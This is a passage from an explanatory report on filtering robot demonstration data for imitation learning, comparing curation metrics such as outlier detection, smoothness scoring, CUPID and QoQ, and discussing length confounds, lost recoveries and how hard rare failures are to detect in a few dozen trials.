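Outlier detection found the mild faults and recovered almost all the lost performance. Choosing demonstrations by smoothness recovered nearly as much, even though it detected these faults no better than guessing. Success rates for some methods varied by 15 to 20 points between training runs, so some of these gains may be luck.

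The early release was much harder to find. None of the five methods that use only actions detected it usefully, and none clearly improved the policy. Scoring by smoothness even ranked the faulty recordings higher, since an arm that has dropped its object can still move smoothly. The nearest-neighbours method, which compares each recording with the most similar ones, did best. It recovered 12 of the 27 points lost, or 45 per cent, although Bedi describes this as a third.

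Random shakes tend to cancel out in training because they vary between demonstrations, but more data doesn't remove an error that demonstrators share, such as releasing too early.

An AUC of 0.00 means that a method ranked every faulty recording above every good one. The variability metric did this because it ranked recordings with more varied actions higher, and shaking makes actions more varied. With its sign reversed, it would have detected the mild faults perfectly. Whether variety indicates a good or a bad recording depends on the kind of fault, which a developer may not know beforehand.

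The audit used a simple simulator and a single task, and Bedi ran each training condition only three times. Bedi also chose one fault that would show in the actions and another that would show only in the resulting situations, so the action-only methods failed partly by design. Every early release made the demonstration fail, so simply checking whether the object reached the goal would have found them all. A fault is more worrying when the outcome looks fine at the time, such as a badly placed surgical clip that leaks a week later.

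Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, repeated the early-release test in a more realistic simulator, where only 16 of the 80 recordings were good. Training on all 80 gave a success rate of 3.3 per cent, and training on the 16 good ones gave 93.3 per cent. Each curation method kept 60 recordings. Training on those kept by the method with the highest AUC, 0.80, gave a success rate of 13.3 per cent, while training on those kept by a method with an AUC of 0.64 gave 90.0 per cent.

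These results are hard to interpret because any set of 60 recordings had to include at least 44 faulty ones, so even the policy with 90 per cent success learned mostly from faulty recordings. A small change in the mixture may have been enough to make the policy hold on instead of releasing early. Some methods also had known good recordings to compare against, which made the task easier.

Faulty recordings ran to the limit of 500 steps, while good ones finished after about 325, so length alone separated them perfectly. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, length no longer distinguished them, and the AUC of outlier detection fell from 1.00 to 0.44. A method can therefore appear to detect poor technique when it only detects long recordings. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), using different metrics for different phases of a task was not the best of three strategies on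 any of three tasks, and it was the worst on two.

Filtering may help even less when demonstrations vary only through ordinary differences between people. *CuraEval* (2026) studied this natural variation among the robomimic operators and found that no filtered dataset had a statistically significant advantage over the full one. Changing the evaluation procedure while keeping the same training runs also reversed an apparent benefit of filtering. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they make the gains in other robomimic studies less convincing. The tests mainly used diffusion policies, which may be less harmed by mixed data than the simpler networks that improved with DemInf.

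### What filtering removes

Filtering could still greatly improve reliability. Suppose A to E contribute 1,000 recordings between them, 60 of which contain a failure. A filter catches 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly removes 20 per cent of the good recordings, which is about what an AUC of 0.88 allows. This leaves 12 failures among 764 recordings, so a policy that samples its actions would fail in 1.6 per cent of cases instead of 6. That is close to A's 1 per cent, without anyone having to identify A. But the filter also discards 188 good recordings to remove 48 bad ones.

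Removing bad demonstrations also shrinks the dataset, and the loss of data can outweigh the gain in quality, particularly when the dataset is small. Guo and colleagues found that adding weaker operators' recordings to good ones raised success, so removing them can lower it. Lee and colleagues found that keeping too few recordings reduced the range of situations covered. They recommend trying several subset sizes, each of which requires another round of training and testing.

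Removing whole recordings is also imprecise. *WARP-RM* (2026) points out that dropping one discards its good segments, while the recordings that remain still contain pauses and fumbles. It instead scores each frame by whether the task is progressing, using a model trained on successful recordings replayed at varying speeds and in reverse. However, scoring individual moments can skew which parts of the task remain. DemInf's scores would remove too many grasps, whereas selecting moments by QoQ's scores kept too many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to them.

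Filters are especially likely to remove recoveries, because recoveries are slow and involve changes of direction. In the peg experiment by Zisselman and colleagues, a filter that selected short recordings would have removed the slow searches that produced the better policy. It might also have removed many of the gallbladder robot's staged recoveries.

Some recoveries are not worth keeping. In the figure-of-eight task, the lower-quality recordings included retries and recoveries, and CUPID improved the policy while keeping mainly the higher-quality recordings. A developer could label deliberate recoveries and exempt them from filtering, then test whether keeping them helps.

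Filters can also misclassify a difficult case as a poor performance. An operation on a badly inflamed gallbladder is likely to take longer and need more corrections than a routine one, whoever performs it. Outlier detection has the same weakness, because the right response to a rare situation can be as unusual as a mistake. As with complication rates, adjusting for difficulty would help only if someone had recorded it.

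### Rare failures in a few dozen trials

Agia and colleagues found that CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 trials on two simpler tasks and after 50 to 100 on Transport. This makes the method practical for policies that fail often, but a reliable policy may not fail in that many trials.

| Policy's failure rate | Chance of no failures in 25 trials | Chance of no failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
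| 10% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

If every trial succeeds, CUPID has no failure to trace back to the data. It can still favour recordings that support the usual successful behaviour, but it can't penalise one that would cause a disaster once in 1,000 cases. If one trial fails, the influence function can link the failure to particular recordings, but the resulting ranking would depend heavily on that trial.

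It is also hard to check whether filtering has made a reliable policy safer. A policy that succeeds in all 25 of 25 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 11 per cent. Showing that filtering had reduced the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 trials each of the policies trained with and without it.

QoQ doesn't need failures, but its good demonstrations have to include the situations that matter. Ten randomly chosen demonstrations have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a situation that arises in one in 100 demonstrations.

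A simulator can run thousands of trials cheaply, but they are useful only if it reproduces the rare failures accurately. Developers can also stage a rare situation on purpose. If a situation occurs once in 100 cases, 25 staged trials provide as many examples as about 2,500 ordinary ones. For surgery, hospitals' records of past complications could help developers decide which situations to stage.
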